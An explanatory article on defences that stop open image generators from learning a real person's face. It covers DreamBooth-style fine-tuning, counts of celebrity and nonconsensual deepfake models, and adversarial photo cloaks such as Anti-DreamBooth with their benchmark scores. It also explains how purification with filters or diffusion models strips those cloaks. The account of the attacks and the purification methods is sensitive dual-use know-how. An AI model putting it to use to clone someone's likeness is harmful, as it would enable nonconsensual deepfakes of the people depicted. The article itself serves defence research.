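# Making generative models resist learning a real person's likeness

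## How a model learns a face from a few photos

Likeness protection is a group of techniques for stopping image generators from producing recognisable pictures of real people without their consent. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change on their own computer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or block a finished picture. It can't do either when someone else runs a copy on their own computer, and that person can also train the copy further.

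Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open image models, came out in 2022. That August, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that three to five casual photos are enough to teach an image model a particular subject, such as somebody's dog, so that the model can place that subject in new scenes. Researchers call this personalization. The same method works on faces, and most defences against misuse are designed to interfere with some part of it.

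### Training a model to predict noise

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. It has an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers z (the latent) and can expand a latent back into an image. A second network, the noise predictor, does the generating. To train it, developers take an image with a caption, compress the image, and mix random noise into the latent:

zₜ = αₜ z + σₜ ε

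Here ε is the noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and t is the timestep, which sets how much of it goes in. The factors αₜ and σₜ are the weights of image and noise at that step. At a low t the picture is almost intact, and at the highest t almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy latent, the timestep and an encoded caption c, and it outputs a prediction ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

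L = E ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

The E stands for an average over images, timesteps and draws of noise. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers L.

Subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy latent and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean latent, (zₜ − σₜ ε̂)/αₜ, so predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and a caption, removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, and then uses the autoencoder to decode the result into a full-size image. Because the network uses the caption in every prediction, it learns to associate the word "dog" with dogs in many poses and settings.

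Some newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use flow matching, which *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) describes as a close relative of diffusion. These models also turn noise into a picture gradually, and users fine-tune them on small sets of photos in much the same way.

### Tying a face to a rare word

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small new set of examples. DreamBooth fine-tunes with the loss above and changes only its inputs. Each photo of the subject gets the caption "a V person", where V stands for a rare word and "person" names the general class. As the loss on these few pairs falls, the weights shift until V in a caption steers the prediction towards this one face. The method needs a V that means almost nothing to the model. Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "special" worked poorly, because training has to separate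 the word from its old meaning before giving it a new one. Random strings of letters also did badly, because the text encoder tends to split them into single letters, which have strong associations of their own.

The class noun lets this work even for somebody who appears nowhere in the original training data. The model already contains a general picture of what people look like from different angles, in different light and with different expressions, so the new photos have to supply only what sets this person apart. Ruiz and colleagues tested the noun's effect on five subjects with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. They scored the results with DINO image similarity, which compares each generated image with each real one using DINO, a vision network trained without labels, and averages the cosine similarity of the network's outputs. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists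 of numbers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Real photos of a subject score 0.774, which is the practical ceiling. The fine-tuned model reached 0.744 with the correct class noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. Some of the backpacks trained under the wrong noun "can" came out cylindrical. In another test, the model produced plausible views of a cat from behind after training on only four frontal photos of it.

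Keeping people out of the training data gives them only limited protection, because a model that can draw people in general has already learned most of what it takes to draw someone who wasn't in that data.

Fine-tuning on so few photos has side effects. The model starts to give the subject's features to everyone in the class, a problem called language drift, and its pictures of the subject fall back on the poses in the photos. DreamBooth counters both with a prior-preservation term. Before fine-tuning starts, the unmodified model generates a set of images from the plain caption "a person", and training then mixes these with the photos:

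L = E [ ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε‖² + λ ‖ε̂(z′, t′, c′) − ε′‖² ]

The first term is the loss on the subject's photos. In the second, z′ is a noisy latent of one of the generated class images, c′ is the plain caption, t′ and ε′ are a separate timestep and noise draw, and λ sets the second term's weight. Across 15 subjects, the second term cut the similarity between random members of the class and the subject from 0.664 to 0.493 and slightly increased variety. It also reduced likeness to the subject from 0.712 to 0.684. The term therefore helps the model keep generating other members of the class, so someone who only wants pictures of one face has little need for it.

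DreamBooth in its original form changes every layer of the network. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Suppose one layer holds a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or a million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and trains only those 16,000 numbers. LoRA can use the same captions and loss as DreamBooth, and people often combine the two methods. Textual Inversion, a still lighter method, leaves the network unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent a new word. It copies the subject less faithfully. On Stable Diffusion, Ruiz and colleagues measured a DINO score of 0.569 for Textual Inversion and 0.668 for DreamBooth.

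### How many such models exist

A LoRA add-on works with any copy of the model it was made for, so one person can train a LoRA on a face and thousands can use it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 downloadable models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Four in five of these models were LoRAs. Users had downloaded the tagged models about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Makers applied the tag loosely, and one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate set of 2,083 likeness models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Many makers reported using as few as 20 photos, and one tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

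The figure leaves out models that people train and keep private, and it doesn't show how many pictures people made with each download.

Much of that collection is no longer on Civitai. The site changed its policy in May 2025 and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, committed to removing every model in the study. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that at least 50,000 models were deleted, and found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, where users had re-uploaded them under names like "Test model". Wang and colleagues searched eight such sites by keyword, with data up to May 2026, and found 935 models of real people. Their search relied on finding models whose purpose was stated openly, so the low number is weak evidence of a decline.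 Sixteen of the 935 targeted particular online creators and came with a statement that the training photos were from the creators' own social media accounts. Altering photos before publishing them would address this situation.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted to one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Their classifier judged that 55.8% showed people who were not public figures. It was right on 88% of a labelled test set, so the exact share is uncertain, but earlier studies had put it near 5%. Board members also shared 864 explicit LoRAs of specific people, nearly all of them famous women. Private people seem to be at risk mainly from tools that work from a single photo without fine-tuning (zero-shot personalization). Nearly all the explicit models circulated through one archive, and 63% of the models in it had disappeared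 from their original host at least once while remaining available to download. Taking a model down after release does little under these conditions, which is the practical argument for preventing models from learning the likeness.

### The attacker, and where a defence can act

A defence has to stop an attacker who has a local copy of the model's weights. Nobody reviews the attacker's captions, and deleting a safety filter is trivial. The attacker also has a few photos of the target. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) and *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) both use four per person in their main experiments. The attacker chooses the model, training method and rare word.

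Experiments do not always assume all of this. Le and colleagues ran many of their tests in a "convenient" setting, where the defender knows in advance which model and caption the attacker will use. They considered this realistic because Stable Diffusion was the only high-quality open model at the time. That was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds. Of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that Cui and colleagues collected, 35.9% were based on SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, and 29.5% on Flux, from a different company. Le and colleagues also tested harder settings, in which the model or caption differs from the one the defender expected, or some unprotected photos of the target have leaked. Park and colleagues add an attacker who processes the photos before training to try to remove the protection. The hardest case is an adaptive attacker, who knows which protection is in use and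 changes method to get around it.

The attacker can also try as many times as they like. Published scores are nearly always averages over a batch of generated images, so they give little indication of how good the best image is. If a defence leaves each image only a 2% chance of being a usable likeness, and the chances are independent, an attacker who generates 200 images has a 98% chance of getting at least one. A failed training run takes some minutes, and the attacker can switch to another model for the next one. The defender has much less room to adapt, because they can't change a photo that is already public or a set of weights that people have already downloaded.

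Fine-tuning takes photos and a pretrained model, and it turns them into a changed model. A defence can intervene at each point:

- **The photos.** A cloak is a small, hard-to-see change to a photo, computed so that a model trained on it learns the person badly. The person in the photo can apply it without help from any model developer, but it covers only the photos that receive it.
- **What the model already knows.** Identity unlearning changes a trained model so that it stops producing a person it could produce before. This matters for well-known people, whose pictures were in the original training data. For everyone else there is nothing to remove, and the class knowledge that makes DreamBooth work has to stay if the model is to draw people at all.
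- **The ability to learn.** Immunization changes the weights before release so that later fine-tuning on a chosen subject fails. Only the developer can do this, and it has no effect on older models already in circulation.

### How researchers score a defence

Two measures from Le and colleagues have become common in work on faces. After fine-tuning, the tester generates a batch of pictures of the person and runs a face detector over them. The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share in which the detector finds no face, and a higher value means better protection. For the remaining pictures, a face-recognition network called ArcFace turns each face into a list of numbers, and the tester takes the cosine similarity between that list and the average for the person's real photos. This is the identity score, ISM, and lower means better protection. (Le and colleagues call it a cosine distance,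 but it behaves as a similarity.)

Neither number is enough alone. A defence may leave few detectable faces that all look like the target, or many faces that look like somebody else. Park and colleagues therefore combine them:

FSS = (1 − FDFR) × ISM

If 30 of 100 generated images show no face and the other 70 have an average identity score of 0.40, FDFR is 0.30 and FSS is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. Park and colleagues compute this product for each person and then average the results, so their published FSS can differ slightly from the product of their published averages.

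The combined score, FSS, can hide differences that matter to an attacker. A model that produces a face in 70 of 100 pictures, with an average identity score of 0.40 for those faces, gets an FSS of 0.28. A model that always produces a face, with an average identity score of 0.28, gets the same FSS. An attacker would much prefer the first model, because they could throw away the 30 failures and keep 70 pictures with a stronger likeness. When a study reports both parts separately, they are more informative than their product.

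Some studies of faces also use DINO similarity, which Ruiz and colleagues established on 30 subjects, all of them objects or pets. It compares whole images, so clothing and background can affect the score. ISM is a better measure of whether a picture shows a given person.

Face recognition has no single identity score above which two faces count as the same person. Whoever operates a system picks a cutoff according to how many false matches they can tolerate, so a border gate and a photo album will have different cutoffs. The suitable cutoff also changes with the network and the kind of photo. Le and colleagues report average scores and set no cutoff. A more useful comparison is with models trained on unprotected photos, which scored between 0.43 and 0.68 in their experiments, depending on the people, the version of Stable Diffusion and the caption. The unprotected models of Park and colleagues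 averaged 0.454. Compared with these scores, the 0.40 in the invented example is close to no protection for the 70 images that show a face.

The score also depends on the training method. For the same people and caption, unprotected DreamBooth models scored 0.63, LoRA models 0.52 and Textual Inversion 0.50. A score of 0.40 would therefore be a large drop in a study that used DreamBooth but a modest one in a study that used Textual Inversion. FDFR also needs a baseline, since 5% to 26% of the images from unprotected models had no detectable face.

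A generated picture can be poor in quality and still identify the person, although many papers report image quality as a sign of protection. A cloak often works by filling the generated pictures with noise, blotches or repeated texture. These defects ruin the picture but can leave the shape of the face, the hair and the expression clear enough for someone who knows the person to recognise them. Park and colleagues observed that most of the earlier cloaks they compared produced obvious artifacts but usually left the subject recognisable. A blotchy sexual deepfake still harms the victim if friends can recognise them.

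Le and colleagues tested protected photos with 40 human viewers. For each of 50 people, they trained one model on ordinary photos and one on protected photos, generated six pictures from each, and asked the viewers how many were of good quality and how many showed the right person. Protection cut the average number of good-quality pictures from 4.72 to 0.42. The number showing the right person fell less steeply, from 3.70 to 1.16. Automatic measures for the same protection, dataset and caption suggested that the protection worked well, with no detectable face in 63% of images and an average identity score of 0.33 for the rest. But viewers still recognised the person in almost one picture in five, so an attacker would need about five attempts for each recognisable image.

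## Anti-DreamBooth and the first cloaks against fine-tuning

Cloaking photos predates DreamBooth. Fawkes, a tool from 2020, altered photos so that face-recognition systems would learn the wrong features for a person, and other researchers used similar changes to disrupt earlier deepfake software. Around the start of 2023, several groups applied the idea to diffusion models. A survey, *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024), credits a method called AdvDM with introducing it to these models. AdvDM and Glaze were meant to protect artists' styles from imitation, and PhotoGuard was meant to protect photos from editing.

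Anti-DreamBooth, which Le and colleagues published the same year, addressed a harder problem than AdvDM. AdvDM defends against Textual Inversion, which leaves the network unchanged, whereas DreamBooth changes the network's weights. The defender therefore has to disrupt a model that doesn't exist yet, because the attacker will create it by training on the cloaked photos. Many later face cloaks kept this formulation, along with the datasets and scores.

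### The two-level problem

The defender has photos x₁, x₂ and so on of one person. To each photo xᵢ they add a change δᵢ, and they publish only xᵢ + δᵢ. No pixel value may move by more than η, the perturbation budget. The attacker then fine-tunes a model on the published photos and ends up with the weights

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ L_DB(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

where L_DB is the DreamBooth loss, including its prior-preservation term. The defender wants the changes that leave θ* as bad as possible at depicting the person.

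The problem has two levels because the defender's goal depends on the outcome of the attacker's training. Every candidate set of changes leads to a different trained model, and one training run took Le and colleagues 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU. "Bad at depicting the person" also has no single measure. They therefore substituted something they could compute, the ordinary noise-prediction loss L of the attacker's model on the original photos:

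δᵢ* = argmax L(θ*, xᵢ), with no pixel of δᵢ larger than η

A model with a high loss on the clean photos reconstructs them badly, and the hope is that it also generates poor images of the person. The method computes the loss at one random timestep at a time, because tracing a pixel's effect through every denoising step of a full generation is impractical.

### The alternating procedure

The defender doesn't have the attacker's model and has to work with a stand-in, called the surrogate model. The simpler of the two main versions of Anti-DreamBooth fine-tunes a surrogate once, on clean photos of the person, and then looks for changes that raise its loss. But the attacker will train on cloaked photos, so their model will drift away from a surrogate that has seen only clean ones. The better-known version, ASPL (alternating surrogate and perturbation learning), keeps updating the surrogate to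 follow that drift:

1. Copy the current surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on a few clean reference photos of the person.
2. Hold the copy fixed and adjust the pixels of each photo that needs protection, so that the copy's loss on it goes up.
3. Discard the copy and train the surrogate itself on the newly cloaked photos, as the attacker would.
4. Go back to the first step, starting from the updated surrogate and the updated photos.

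The pixel adjustments use projected gradient steps. Ordinary training moves the weights to lower the loss. Here the weights stay still, and the software works out how each pixel affects the loss and moves the pixels to raise it:

δᵢ ← clip(δᵢ + α · sign(∇L), −η, η)

The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient ∇L, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount α. The clip, or "projection", pulls any value that has gone past the budget η back to the limit. Le and colleagues used α = 0.005 and η = 0.05, so ten steps in one direction take a pixel value to its limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is a change of about 13 on a 0-to-255 scale.

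ASPL only approximates the formal problem, which concerns the loss on clean photos after a complete training run. Step 2 instead raises the loss on cloaked photos for a partly trained copy of the model. There is no mathematical guarantee that this raises the loss in the formal problem, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

### Scores against an attacker the defender has predicted

The experiments used 50 people from each of two datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. Each person had 12 photos: four to train the surrogate, four to cloak, and four kept clean for a test of leaked photos. The attacker trained DreamBooth on the four cloaked photos and generated 30 pictures per caption. In the results below, the defender knew the attacker's model and caption, and the test used the same caption as training.

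| Photos and attacker's model | No face found, unprotected | No face found, cloaked | Identity score, unprotected | Identity score, cloaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7% | 63% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| VGGFace2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7% | 71% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| VGGFace2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10% | 31% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
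| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6% | 16% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7% | 28% | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The cloak did much worse on CelebA-HQ. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, more than two thirds of the pictures still had a face, and those faces had an average identity similarity score of 0.50. Le and colleagues suggest that CelebA-HQ photos vary less in pose and quality, which weakens the combined effect of the changes. The simpler version, with its fixed surrogate, did slightly better than ASPL here.

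Changing only the caption at generation time also weakens the protection. When the attacker prompted the Stable Diffusion 1.4 model fine-tuned on VGGFace2 photos for a "dslr portrait" instead of a photo, the share of pictures without a face fell from 80% to 17%. The faces still had a fairly low identity score of 0.28, but the attacker had many more of them to choose from. *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) tested ten captions on CelebA-HQ and found that the protection from both AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth deteriorated as the caption differed more from the one used in training.

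A larger budget protects better but degrades the photo more. On VGGFace2, a budget of 0.01 left the identity score at 0.58, close to the unprotected 0.63. A budget of 0.03 lowered the score to 0.38, and a budget of 0.15 lowered it to 0.15, with obvious changes to the photo. Even moderate budgets visibly degrade the photo. In *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Mi, Tang and colleagues showed 50 participants pairs of photos cloaked at a budget of 8 out of 255. One photo in each pair carried their own cloak, VCPro, which concentrates on the important regions of a picture and is designed to be less visible. When the other photo carried Anti-DreamBooth's cloak, participants preferred the look of the VCPro photo in 88% of votes on VGGFace2 and 96% on CelebA-HQ.

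Later re-runs broadly confirm the drop in likeness, but its size varies so much between set-ups that no single figure describes how well the cloak works. In *Location Matters*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 people from each collection. Anti-DreamBooth lowered the identity score from 0.67 to 0.35 on VGGFace2 and from 0.71 to 0.35 on CelebA-HQ. On VGGFace2, only 32% of the pictures lacked a face, half the original figure. Park and colleagues found a weaker effect against LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the score fell from 0.454 to 0.325 and 95% of pictures still showed a face. The original test against LoRA, which used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and different people, had found a drop from 0.52 to 0.23, with faces in only 36% of pictures.

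### When the attacker's model or caption differs

A defender usually has to guess which model the attacker will use. Le and colleagues computed cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them against an attacker who trained version 2.1. The resulting pictures had an identity score of 0.31, and 62% had no face, practically the same as when the two models matched. When the attacker trained version 2.0, the figures were 0.27 and 70%. Alternating between three surrogate models (versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1) to compute the cloaks lowered the identity score on version 2.0 to 0.24 and raised the share of pictures without a face to 79%.

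These models are all closely related. Park and colleagues computed Anti-DreamBooth cloaks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on SDXL, which has a different autoencoder, text encoders and main network. The combined score FSS was 0.693 with the cloak and 0.662 without it, so the cloak gave no protection. People now build many fine-tuned models on SDXL, so this test is more relevant than the one between versions 1.4 and 2.1.

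The attacker can also pick a different rare word, which lowered the share of pictures without a face from 63% to 34%, while the identity score stayed low at 0.30. When the attacker trained with the "dslr portrait" caption and then asked for "a photo", 93% of the pictures had a face of nearly normal quality, but the identity score was only 0.15, so the model was drawing somebody else. When the prompt was the portrait caption used in training, the same model scored 0.37, and about half its pictures had a face. An attacker would naturally use the portrait caption. Le and colleagues give no scores for unprotected models trained in these two ways, so it is uncertain how much of each result comes from the cloak.

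The cloak also worked against other training methods, cutting the identity score for Textual Inversion from 0.50 to 0.12. Zhao, Duan and colleagues, in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023), found that it worked against several kinds of fine-tuning, for artistic styles as well as faces. The one test on a commercial system used Astria, a personalization service whose workings the researchers couldn't see. Cloaked photos of two people produced visibly worse pictures under two model settings, but the researchers compared the pictures only by eye.

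### Why a small change can spoil training

Random noise as strong as a cloak does nothing to fine-tuning, so noise alone can't explain the damage a cloak does. In *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that a cloak breaks the match between a photo and its caption. They examined this with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers, placing a picture close to a description that fits it. Clean portraits were close to captions such as "a photo of a person's face". Cloaked portraits were well away from those captions, though they look nearly the same to people, and a classifier built on CLIP was more likely to label them "noise" than "person".

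During fine-tuning, each of these mismatched photos has a caption with the rare word V in it. Every photo contains both the face and the cloak's pattern, so the network can lower its loss by tying V to either one. Liu and colleagues argue that the fine-grained pattern is easier to learn than a face, so V comes to stand for the pattern. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a model learns whichever feature reduces the loss most easily, even if it is the wrong one. This would explain why the generated pictures look much worse than the training photos. A model that merely copied those photos would produce faces with faint noise on them.

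They used this explanation to build an attack that interferes with the link between V and the pattern during training, and it recovered much of the likeness. That supports the account, although they measured only four people, and even models trained on clean photos scored below zero on their identity measure. The CLIP result is also indirect, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder but never runs the training photos through CLIP's image network. The shift that Liu and colleagues measured is therefore better read as a symptom of the mismatch than as the way it does harm.

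Park and colleagues borrow a different explanation from earlier research. The noise predictor makes a characteristic error on a cloaked photo, and fine-tuning trains it to compensate. When the model later generates a picture from scratch, there is no cloak to compensate for, so the correction appears as blotches or texture. On this view, the errors need to share a direction across all the photos, or the corrections will partly cancel. They found that maximizing the error without setting its direction raised its average size from 40.5 to 57.4 but reduced FSS only from 0.406 to 0.346.

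Anti-DreamBooth's standard version also raises each photo's loss in no set direction. Le and colleagues suspected that the effects might cancel out, so they built a version that pushed every photo towards one target image. It barely worked, with an identity score of 0.57 against 0.63 for no protection. Park and colleagues may have found the reason. Pulling a photo's error towards a fixed target can also make the error smaller, which is the goal of the attacker's training. Experiments have not settled either account, but both attribute the problem to something the model learns from the cloaked photos as a group.

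### When the attacker also has clean photos

If the model has to learn the pattern from the photos as a group, a clean photo among them should weaken the defence disproportionately. The clean photo pairs V with the face and no pattern, so the shortcut doesn't work for that photo. Le and colleagues tested this by keeping the attacker's set at four photos and replacing one, two or three cloaked photos with clean ones from the reserve.

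Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to support their own defence, which changes the model instead of the photos. They scored the pictures with DINO similarity instead of face recognition. Two newer cloaks, VCPro and SEAL, have their own mixing tests. SEAL, from Yang and colleagues, changes only 5% of a photo's pixels and targets the autoencoder instead of the noise predictor.

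| Share of photos cloaked | Anti-DreamBooth: no face found | Anti-DreamBooth: identity score | Anti-DreamBooth, 2025 re-run: DINO similarity | SEAL: no face found | VCPro: image quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 93% | 2.06 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 88% | 2.71 |
| 50% | 29% | 0.53 | – | 69% | 2.89 |
| 25% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 33% | 3.50 |
| 0% | 7% | 0.63 | 0.70 | – | 3.95 |

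Le and colleagues are generous in describing their defence as still effective when half the photos are cloaked. Cloaking all four photos lowered the identity score by 0.30, but cloaking two lowered it by only 0.10. Multiplying the two published averages gives an approximate FSS of 0.12 with four cloaked photos, 0.38 with two, and 0.56 with one, which is barely below the 0.59 with none.

The cloak did even worse in the re-run, where one clean photo removed about half of its effect on DINO similarity. With three clean photos, the score was 0.695, against 0.699 with no protection. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in SimAC, a later refinement of Anti-DreamBooth. With every photo cloaked, SimAC had a better score of 0.44, but this rose to 0.58 with one clean photo and 0.70 with three. Small differences in this data deserve little weight, since AdvDM appeared to protect slightly better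 with one clean photo than with none.

SEAL holds up better. When three of the four photos were clean, a third of the generated pictures still had no face, compared with 8% for Anti-DreamBooth. But the test covered ten people and reported no identity scores, so it is unknown how closely the other two thirds resembled the person. The VCPro figures measure picture quality, not likeness. Mi and colleagues conclude that their protection lasts as long as more than half the photos carry it, but at exactly half, the quality score had already recovered from 2.06 to 2.89, compared with 3.95 for an unprotected model.

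In all these tests, the attacker trains on the whole mixture. But an attacker who has three clean photos and can tell which they are already has enough for DreamBooth and has no reason to include the fourth, however strong its cloak. The mixing scores therefore apply only to an attacker who can't tell the photos apart or doesn't bother to, who is weaker than the adaptive attacker a defence should be tested against.

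### Whether platforms could cloak every photo

Le and colleagues answer that clean photos would stop being a problem if every social media site adopted their system, with support from lawmakers. Mi and colleagues hope the same for VCPro. If platforms did the cloaking, users wouldn't need technical skill, and a platform could cloak a photo that a friend had posted even if the person in it didn't know about the upload.

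Cloaking at upload would work well for someone whose pictures all appear on participating sites from now on. The online creators whom Wang and colleagues found among the targets come close to this, at least for their future posts, but most adults don't. Lee and colleagues point to photos that people have already shared and photos that catch someone unintentionally. A platform could cloak the old pictures it still hosts, but not copies that other people have saved. It also couldn't cloak pictures on a former partner's phone, on a school website or in a newspaper's archive, or stills from a video, unless somebody uploaded them again.

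Partial coverage protects people less than it might seem to, because an attacker needs so few photos. Suppose 60 photos of someone are available and platforms have cloaked 90% of them. An attacker who picks four at random has about a one in three chance of getting at least one clean photo. An attacker who looks for clean photos has six to choose from, which is more than DreamBooth requires. Coverage here would have to reach about 97% to leave fewer than three clean photos.

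Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Park and colleagues measured about 92 seconds per photo for Anti-DreamBooth on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, a platform with a million uploads a day would need over 1,000 of these cards running continuously. SEAL takes about 18 seconds per photo on a data-centre GPU, and newer methods are faster. The platform would also have to persuade users to accept slightly degraded pictures and make sure its own resizing and compression didn't weaken the cloak. Whenever a new family of image models came out, the platform could compute fresh cloaks for the photos on its servers, but copies people had already downloaded would keep the old ones.

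## Whether cloaks survive when the photos are cleaned first

In the experiments so far, the attacker trained on cloaked photos unaltered. An attacker can also process the photos first to weaken or remove the cloak, a step researchers call purification. Ordinary image filters do this by smoothing out fine patterns. Diffusion purifiers add noise to a photo and use a pretrained model to remove it, and general-purpose image models can redraw the whole picture. None of these methods requires knowing which cloak a photo carries. An attacker who doesn't suspect a cloak until a training run fails can still clean the photos and train again.

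### Four face cloaks and three kinds of purification

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested Anti-DreamBooth and three cloaks that build on it. SimAC selects the most effective timesteps to attack instead of drawing them at random, DisDiff disrupts the model's use of the caption, and HF-ADB (High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth) puts its strongest changes along the edges in a photo. The researchers cleaned the cloaked photos with conventional smoothing filters, the diffusion purifier DiffPure, or GrIDPure, a variant of DiffPure by Zhao, Duan and colleagues that works on overlapping patches in repeated light passes. They then used the cleaned photos to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth.

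Their main table covers one person from VGGFace2, with 30 generated pictures per caption. For Anti-DreamBooth and the caption used in training, the combined score FSS works out as follows:

- Ordinary photos: (1 − 0.03) × 0.69 = 0.67
- Cloaked photos: (1 − 0.27) × 0.40 = 0.29
- Cloaked photos after DiffPure: (1 − 0) × 0.61 = 0.61

DiffPure therefore restored about 84% of what the cloak had taken away. The same formula gives these scores for the other combinations, where 0.67 means no protection:

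| Cloak | Not purified | Smoothing filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Anti-DreamBooth kept some effect against the filters, but the other cloaks kept almost none against any cleaning method. HF-ADB hardly protected this person even before cleaning. SimAC's score of 0.71 after filtering is higher than the score for ordinary photos, which gives an idea of how much results from one person can vary by chance.

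With a portrait caption, Anti-DreamBooth looked much stronger before purification. Nine in ten pictures had no face, so its identity score of 0.19 rests on only three pictures. Purifying the photos with DiffPure raised the FSS from 0.02 to 0.35, close to the 0.38 for ordinary photos. DiffPure is also fast. Chen and colleagues report that it takes about four seconds per photo on a data-centre GPU.

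An extended version of the study adds a second person, for whom SimAC's cloak left only one picture in 30 with a detectable face. After DiffPure, every picture had a detectable face, with an identity score of 0.73. Chen and colleagues say the trend holds for other people too. They say they did not average across people because scores vary with the person and the caption, but that variation is a good reason to test more people.

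Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind SEAL, ran a larger test while trying to build a better cloak. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, they used 50 people from each of the two usual datasets. They ran GrIDPure until further passes made little difference, then trained DreamBooth. On CelebA-HQ, the identity score was 0.64 for purified Anti-DreamBooth photos and 0.69 for the original photos. In both cases, about one generated picture in ten lacked a face. SimAC, AdvDM and Mist (a cloak designed for artworks) protected even less, with scores between 0.66 and 0.67.

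Even the small remaining gap may not come from the cloak, because purification also alters the face. Park and colleagues separated the two effects by running cloaked and uncloaked photos of ten people through the same two purifiers, which regenerate each photo with a large image model. The FSS for Anti-DreamBooth photos was 0.409 with one purifier and 0.430 with the other, compared with 0.408 and 0.389 for uncloaked photos, so the cloak no longer had a protective effect. The newest cloak in their study, from November 2026, withstood light processing such as compression but also failed against these two purifiers.

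### Why purification works

A diffusion purifier starts by mixing random noise into the cloaked photo, just as developers do when they train a diffusion model. It then has to work out which clean picture y could have produced the noisy version x̃. In terms of probability,

p(y | x̃) ∝ p(x̃ | y) · p(y)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate picture fits the noisy picture x̃. The second measures how common pictures like the candidate are among the photos the purifier was trained on. Both factors are high for the face without the cloak. The face with the cloak fits x̃ slightly better, but its second factor is tiny because almost no natural photo contains such a pattern. The purifier therefore removes the cloak along with the noise.

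Cloaks are generally vulnerable to cleaning because they are unnatural signals, and a generative model that has learned what natural pictures look like can remove them. Smoothing filters rely on a much simpler assumption about natural pictures, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values except at edges. Chen and colleagues point out that the pixel changes in these cloaks don't follow the structure of the picture, so a filter can suppress them and leave the outlines of the face in place.

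Yang, Cao and colleagues illustrated the effect by purifying clean and cloaked images many times. The results varied far more from run to run than the original clean and cloaked images differed from each other. As the purifier added more noise, the two groups of results merged. A defender has very little control over whether a particular fine pattern appears in the purified image.

Purification can also damage the likeness the attacker wants to copy. The more noise the attacker adds, the more of the face the model has to generate, and the result may look like someone else. The attacker needs enough noise to remove the cloak but not so much that the person's identifying features are lost. This usually seems possible when the cloak is limited to about 13 levels out of 255, because the face is a far stronger signal than the cloak. The defender can make the cloak stronger, which makes it more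 visible, or try to put it in parts of the picture that a purifier can't change without also changing the face.

### General-purpose image models

DiffPure and GrIDPure are research tools made to remove this kind of pattern. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker needs special tools in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*. They used ordinary models that alter a picture according to a short written instruction, without adapting them to any protection. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about how the protection works. Their eight case studies cover six protection schemes, most of them watermarks or defences for artworks.

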